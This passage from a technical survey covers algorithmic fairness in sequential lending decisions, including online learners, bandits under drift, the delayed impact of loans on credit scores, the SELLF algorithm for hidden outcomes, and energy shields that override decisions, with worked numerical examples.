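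Equal overall error rates are achievable if every rule has the same overall error rate in both groups. The lender runs a separate learner for each group using multiplicative weights, which gives each rule a weight and lowers it whenever the rule is wrong. In the example, group A's learner soon settles on the second rule and makes about 100 mistakes over the year. Group B's learner refuses everyone in the first half and makes no mistakes. When the strike ends, the rule of refusing everyone has still made 50 fewer mistakes than the next-best rule, so the learner wrongly refuses about 67 applicants before switching rules. It then makes another 33 mistakes, so both groups end the year with an error rate of 25%.

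This result depends on the learner being slow. If it had switched as soon as the strike ended, it would have made only 50 mistakes in group B, and the error rates would have been 25% in group A and 12.5% in group B. Blum and colleagues prove that learners designed to adapt quickly cannot guarantee equal error rates. The lender achieves equality by serving group B worse than it could. Even though the slow learner's overall error rates are equal, the types of mistakes differ between groups, since a good borrower has a 50% chance of refusal in group B and 25% in group A.

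All these results assume that the learner sees every outcome. The impossibility results still apply to a lender that sees less, but the positive result may not. For example, a lender that refuses everyone in group B would not find out that the strike had ended.

### What remains possible when less can change

More is possible if applicants' features and groups come from one fixed distribution and only the outcomes can be adversarial. *A Unified Approach to Fair Online Learning via Blackwell Approachability* (Chzhen, Giraud and Stoltz, 2021) gives a test of whether a learning goal and a fairness constraint are compatible in this setting. Suppose the lender knew in advance how outcomes would depend on features and groups. A learner without that knowledge can guarantee both goals if and only if, for every such dependence, the informed lender would have a policy that meets both on average.

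By this test, the lender can have calibrated scores and equal average scores in both groups by giving everyone the overall repayment rate as their score, but this is unhelpful. Calibration within each group is harder when the lender cannot see group membership. Even if outcomes depend on the group only through the features, in the worst case the calibration error and the gap in average scores add up to at least Δ, the largest gap in acceptance rates that those features allow. If Δ is 0.30, the lender can have calibrated scores with a gap of up to 0.30, no gap with a calibration error of up to 0.30, or something in between.

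*Online Omniprediction with Long-Term Constraints* (Bechavod, Lu and Roth, 2025) allows every outcome to be adversarial and replaces equality with separate limits. A decision-maker drops any action that has ever broken one of its constraints and takes the best remaining action according to a forecast. With 20 possible actions, it breaks a constraint at most 20 times, however long it continues, and its regret is of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. An extension gives similar bounds for many overlapping subsets of rounds at once. The paper's example of a subset is hot days, when electricity is expensive, but a lender could use the rounds in which members of group B apply.

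Such limits could cap the harm done to each group, but they would not equalise the groups' error rates. The method also requires data on how every action would have turned out, and it is compared only with actions that never break a constraint. In a long series of good and bad years, there may be no such action. *Dynamic Regret Bounds for Online Omniprediction with Long Term Constraints* (2025) relaxes the comparison requirement for slowly changing environments by letting the comparison action change, as long as it satisfies the current round's constraints.

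### Bandits under drift

Bandit research covers some kinds of drift but offers little protection for groups. *Bandits for Efficient Experimentation* (Das, Radji and colleagues, 2026) considers farmers who try new seeds or fertilisers over several seasons. In every season, each farmer's expected reward should be at least a chosen share of what an established policy would give. The expected number of violations is roughly proportional to the number of features and hardly grows with time.

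This promise compares each person's rewards with those under the old policy, not with other people's rewards. If the old policy earned 0.20 for members of group A and 0.10 for members of group B, a new policy that earns 0.40 and 0.10 complies, even though it triples the gap between the groups. The method also assumes that drift changes only the noise in the rewards, not each action's average reward, so it doesn't cover changes like a recession.

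*Online Learning with Multiple Fairness Regularizers via Graph-Structured Feedback* (Zhou, Mareček and Shorten, 2025) deals with fairness requirements that change. In its example, a platform sells political advertising, and the law may require equal opportunity for parties without specifying whether this means equal spending, equal reach or something else. A graph records which fairness measures each action affects and which other actions' rewards the learner sees after taking it. The learner's reward is its income minus a penalty for each measure, and both can change from round to round.

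This does compare groups, here the parties, but it sets no limit on unfairness because a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. If an advertisement earns 5 units more than the fairest alternative and adds 3 units of penalties, the best policy is to show it.

Guarantees about individuals hold up better under drift than guarantees about groups. Xue and colleagues' Lipschitz condition concerns only the policy, so it holds regardless of who applies. Zhang and Wang assume that visitors come from a fixed distribution, but their merit condition covers every possible visitor. A frozen policy that met this condition would still meet it under a different mix of visitors, provided that each kind of visitor responded as before. Neither condition limits the gap between groups, so none of these four methods gives a group guarantee to a lender with bandit feedback and a drifting population.

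### When loans change the borrowers

Lending can itself change who will be able to repay. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model this with a credit score that rises when a borrower repays, falls when the borrower defaults and stays the same after a refusal. If repaying adds 10 points and defaulting costs 15, a loan to someone who repays with probability ρ changes their score on average by

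10ρ − 15(1 − ρ) = 25ρ − 15

Adding this up over everyone who gets a loan and dividing by the size of the group gives the change in the group's average score. Loans help borrowers on average if ρ is above 0.60. In the earlier experiment on capped exploration, the lender made $200 on a repaid loan and lost $500 on a default. With those amounts, the lender breaks even when ρ is about 0.71.

Suppose the groups contain these types of applicant, and that four times as many people apply from group A as from group B:

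| Chance of repaying | Group A, per 100 | Group B, per 100 | Profit per loan | Change in score per loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 0 | $130 | +7.5 |
| 80% | 0 | 20 | $60 | +5 |
| 70% | 0 | 20 | −$10 | +2.5 |
| 20% | 40 | 60 | −$360 | −10 |

The next table gives the most profitable policy without a constraint and under two fairness criteria.

| Constraint | Accepted, A | Accepted, B | Average score, A | Average score, B |
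|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20% | +4.5 | +1.0 |
| Demographic parity | 60% | 60% | +4.5 | −0.5 |
| Equal opportunity | 49% | 40% | +3.7 | +1.5 |

Under parity, the lender lends to people in group B who will probably default, because avoiding those loans would mean lending less to group A. For each bad loan it avoided, the lender would save $360 but give up four good loans worth $130 each. As a result, group B ends up with a lower average score than before. If the groups were equally large, the lender would accept 40% of each, and parity would raise group B's average score by 1.5.

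Liu and colleagues prove that both criteria can lead to improvement, stagnation or decline, and that parity sometimes causes decline where equal opportunity does not. In their model, the most profitable policy never lowers a group's average score, because they assume that any loan the lender expects to profit from also raises the borrower's expected score. This assumption fails if a lender profits from loans that harm its customers. Even in the example, the unconstrained lender leaves group B 3.5 points further behind group A.

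The model also covers only one round and assumes that refusal does no harm. If measurement error leads the lender to underestimate how often group B repays, the lender starts out lending too little to that group, so the fairness criteria are less likely to cause decline. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* credits D'Amour and colleagues (2020), along with Liu and colleagues, with showing that fairness in every round does not ensure fairness over time.

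If the lender knows how loans affect credit scores, it can set its acceptance rates according to that effect. In the example, it would accept 40% of group B, the rate that raises the group's average score most, and leave its lending to group A unchanged. This would cost it $200 for every 100 applicants from group B. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) uses records that include a measure of how each person fared after an earlier model's decision. The user writes a constraint on this delayed effect in the same form as in RobinHood. The lender would have to record, for example, each applicant's credit score a year after the decision.

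### What fairness costs now and later

Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, use a similar model but define fairness by the result of the lending. After the lender has made its loans, the groups' average scores may differ by at most α. The price of fairness is the largest share of profit that the lender can lose by following this rule.

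In a single round, the price approaches 100% as α approaches zero, even if the two groups' scores are distributed almost identically. For example, suppose the groups have equal averages and differ in only 1% of their members, and all the profitable borrowers are in that 1% of group A. Each loan to them raises group A's average, so a very small α rules out almost all of the lender's profit. But the lender had little profit to lose, which isn't visible when the price is measured as a share.

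Over many rounds, the lender can recover some of the cost. Jabbari and Wang call people with a 70% chance of repaying investment candidates, because a loan to them loses money on average but improves their score. Suppose repaying raises such a person's chance of repaying the next loan to 80%. The first loan loses $10 on average. With probability 0.7 it leads to a second loan that earns $60 on average, so the two loans together earn an average of $32. Jabbari and Wang prove that simple policies that prioritize improving scores can make disparities vanish in the long run at low cost. The result depends on loans making people better able to repay, since Jabbari and Wang's model treats the chance of repaying as a function of the score. If repaying a loan raised the score but not the chance of repaying the next one, the second loan would lose money too.

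Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, ask when a fairer policy would also have been better for the lender. They consider policies that minimise a weighted sum of unfairness and the lender's loss on today's applicants. They then evaluate each policy on the population that its own decisions have produced. One weight on fairness dominates another if its policy does at least as well on both measures in that later population and better on one.

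At the break-even point, where an applicant has a 71% chance of repaying, a loan earns the lender nothing on average today. If repaying raises that chance to 80%, the next loan is worth $60. If the applicant defaults, the lender can refuse the next loan. Accepting the applicant is therefore worth about $43 later (71% of $60), whereas a refused applicant stays at break-even, so a later loan would still earn nothing on average. Accepting people slightly below break-even costs very little today and brings almost the same later gain.

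Valdrighi and colleagues prove a general version for a criterion that minimises the burden on the worse-off group and never lowers anyone's acceptance rate. If disadvantaged applicants at break-even end up less costly to the lender when accepted than when refused, every fairness weight below some positive level is dominated, so a lender that ignores fairness hurts itself. Under criteria that equalise the groups' burdens, the lender may also accept fewer people from group A, so the result also requires its gain on group B to exceed its loss on group A. On FICO data, small fairness weights were dominated when refusals cost the lender nothing.

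A gain for the lender doesn't always mean that applicants are better off. Suppose the lender measures its success by how few mistakes it makes, not by profit. It is wrong half the time about someone with a 50% chance of repaying. If that person takes a loan and defaults, and their chance of repaying falls to 10%, the lender becomes more accurate, because it can now refuse them and be wrong only 10% of the time.

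### Long-term fairness when outcomes are hidden

The analyses of delayed effects above assume the lender knows how likely each applicant is to repay. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, by the same three authors, drops this assumption. The lender sees repayment outcomes only for the applicants it approves, and fills in the missing ones with a model's predictions.

One measure of long-term fairness is the gap in base rates, because it reflects whether decisions have helped both groups become able to repay. The predictions distort this gap in a simple way. Let r be the share of a group that the lender rejects, and ε the average amount by which the model overestimates repayment among those people. The group's base rate then appears too high by rε, so

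observed gap = true gap + r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀

Suppose the lender rejects 30% of group A and overestimates the repayment rate of those rejected applicants by 0.05, and rejects 60% of group B and overestimates theirs by 0.20. If the true base rates are 0.600 for group A and 0.495 for group B, the lender estimates them as 0.600 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.615 and 0.495 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.615. The lender therefore reports no gap between the groups, although the true gap is 0.105.

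The same correction has the opposite sign for the accuracy gap, because overestimating repayment makes refusals look like mistakes. For equal opportunity, the error multiplies the true positive rate by 1 − rε/b, where b is the base rate with predictions filled in. If the actual true positive rate were 0.70 in both groups, the lender would measure 0.68 in group A and 0.56 in group B, so the predictions can create a gap as well as hide one.

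#### Conditions the lender can check

The true gap in base rates or accuracy stays within a limit ω if the observed gap and the distortion r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀ are each within ω/2. For a limit of 0.05, that means at most 0.025 each. The distortion in the example is more than four times that. Equal opportunity needs stricter limits, which tighten as prediction errors grow.

The lender can't calculate ε for people it rejected, so it estimates the error from people it accepted, reweighted to resemble the rejected ones. To keep the weights small, it includes everyone accepted by any policy so far. Suppose three successive policies each accepted a certain type of person with probability 0.20. Someone of this type would have had a 49% chance of being accepted by at least one of them. The latest policy rejects this type with probability 0.80, so the weight is proportional to 0.80/0.49, or 1.6. If the lender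 used only people accepted by the latest policy, this ratio would be 0.80/0.20, or 4.

The paper then adds a margin for sampling error, which grows with the square root of the average squared weight and shrinks with the square root of the number of loans. The true gap is within ω with high probability if the observed gap is at most ω/2 and the rejection rates, multiplied by these error bounds, add up to at most ω/2. As printed, the bound limits only how far the model overestimates repayment, so the lender would also need a matching bound on underestimates.

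As with other weighted estimates, the weights can't cover types of applicant that no past policy accepted. They also depend only on acceptance probabilities, so they are wrong if the mix of applicants differed between policies. A simulator can keep the mix the same by restarting from the same population, but a real lender's applicants may have changed since it made its earlier loans.

#### SELLF

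The paper builds these conditions into an algorithm called SELLF, based on PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that adjusts a policy in small steps towards decisions with higher long-run rewards. SELLF penalizes the policy when the observed gap exceeds ω/2. A second penalty grows with the squared weights, which discourages the policy from refusing types of applicant it has rarely accepted. SELLF trains the prediction model on accepted applicants, reweighted to represent everyone.

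The second penalty must be neither too weak nor too strong. In the lending simulation, weights below 0.1 let the true and observed gaps diverge. A weight of 0.2 made the policy accept too many people and gave the largest true gap of any setting tested.

The authors compared SELLF with other methods in three simulations that start from real data. In the first, applicants have credit scores from 1 to 10 based on FICO data, and a score rises by 1 after repayment and falls by 1 after default. The lender gains 0.2 on a repaid loan and loses 0.8 on a default. The table gives the average gap in true positive rates and the total profit, with a limit of 0.05 on the gap.

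| Method | True gap | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no fairness constraint | 0.38 | 625 |
| POCAR, gap measured on accepted applicants | 0.37 | 627 |
| POCAR, every outcome visible | 0.05 | 157 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 246 |
| SELLF, refusing anyone below a 25% chance of acceptance | 0.05 | 326 |

POCAR, an earlier algorithm for long-term fairness, did no better than the unconstrained lender when it measured the gap on accepted applicants, because that gap is always zero. SELLF met the limit without seeing the hidden outcomes, though the paper reports its gap as 0.05 in the text and 0.03 in the results table. Its profit was about 60% lower than the unconstrained lender's. The last version never accepts some applicants, which violates the theory's assumption, but it still came close to the limit and earned more.

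SELLF also earned more than the version of POCAR that saw every outcome. Extra information can't make the best achievable policy worse, so POCAR's result is not an upper bound on earnings, and part of the difference probably comes from how the authors tuned each method. They report the settings that earned most while meeting the limit. If they used the true gap to check the limit, a lender could not tune the algorithm in the same way, because the true gap can be measured only in a simulator.

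The second simulation used COMPAS records and compared the accuracy of bail decisions across races. SELLF's gap was 0.05, compared with 0.09 for PPO, with almost no loss of reward. The third used a Brazilian school exam and compared pass rates. SELLF's gap was 0.12 and PPO's was 0.15, and no method came close to the limit. The assumed dynamics and initial differences between students largely determined the pass rates, so admission decisions had little influence on them.

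Each algorithm trained for 500,000 simulated steps. A lender could not experiment on that many people, and a simulator is useful only if it correctly models how loans affect borrowers. The authors suggest future work on a version that learns from past records.

### Overriding decisions as they happen

A lender can also keep its policy unchanged and correct individual decisions. A fairness shield is a small program that tracks a measure, such as the difference in acceptance rates so far, and overrides some decisions to keep that measure in range.

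*Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) introduces shields with the example of two companies that have paid equally for advertising space. Each should get between 40% and 60% of the slots. Suppose company A has had 40 of the first 100, and the platform is about to give the next one to company B. Company A's share would fall to 40/101, just below 40%, so a simple shield gives it the slot instead. If company A already had 45 slots, the shield would not intervene. Such a shield can keep the share within the range, but it does not move the share towards 50%, so a biased platform may keep it near the limit forever.

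An energy shield intervenes at random, with a probability that rises as the measure moves away from a chosen point. The imperfect lender from the first section accepts 56% of group A and 44% of group B. When the running gap favours group A, the shield may refuse an applicant the lender accepted from group A, or accept one it refused from group B. To reduce the gap from 0.12 to 0.05, the shield must flip 6.25% of these decisions when the gap is 0.05. The acceptance rates become 52.5% and 47.5%, and the shield overrides 3.5% of all decisions.

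If the policy's acceptance rates stay fixed, the running gap converges to the chosen value with probability 1. Cano and colleagues also bound the probability that the gap is outside a tolerated range at any given time, but only if the policy's own gap lies inside that range. For the lender, with groups of equal size and a range of ±0.15, the bound falls below 5% after about 20,000 applicants. The bound is very cautious, because the sampling error in the gap is only about 0.03 after 1,000 applicants. Their method for designing a shield therefore calculates the early risk exactly and uses the bound only for later rounds.

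#### When the decision-maker changes

Retraining the policy can change its acceptance rates, and the shield may not have the new rates. In that case, no shield that leaves the policy any real influence can guarantee that a running share converges to a single value, but an energy shield can still keep it within a range in the long run.

In the advertising example, let the probability of an override be 4(m − 0.5)², where m is company A's share so far. At a share of 0.25, this equals 0.25. Even if the platform never chose company A again, the shield would give it a quarter of the slots, enough to keep its share from falling further. By the same reasoning, the share cannot stay above 0.75. A steeper function also tested in the paper, 1 − exp(−128(m − 0.5)²), narrows the range to between 0.43 and 0.57 but makes the shield intervene more often.

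This guarantee doesn't limit how long the share may spend outside the range first. The theorem also covers only a single share, such as the proportion of loans that go to group A when the groups compete for each loan, and not the difference between two groups' acceptance rates. The experiment with a changing decision-maker also used a single share. The decision-maker's preference for one company rose and fell in waves, and the energy shields helped keep the share near the target. The experiment with two groups shows that a shield can control a gap, but in that example the shield widened it, from 0.30 under the policy alone to 0.50.

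For a lender, the bigger objection is that the shield changes decisions without regard to who would repay. The imperfect lender refuses 56 of every 100 applicants in group B, and only 8 of those 56 would repay. If the shield accepts some of them at random, about 86% of the extra loans will go bad. Of the loans it takes away from group A, 86% would have been repaid. Moving the cut-offs would close the same gap with fewer bad loans, so a shield makes more sense as a backstop than as the main method. The shield also needs a measure that is available immediately, which rules out true positive rates.

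A running average also reacts more slowly the longer it runs. After 9,000 decisions with no gap, a gap of 0.30 over the next 1,000 would raise the running gap only to 0.03, so the shield would hardly respond. A lender whose applicants keep changing would do better to measure the gap over recent decisions, although Cano and colleagues' guarantees apply to an average over the whole history.
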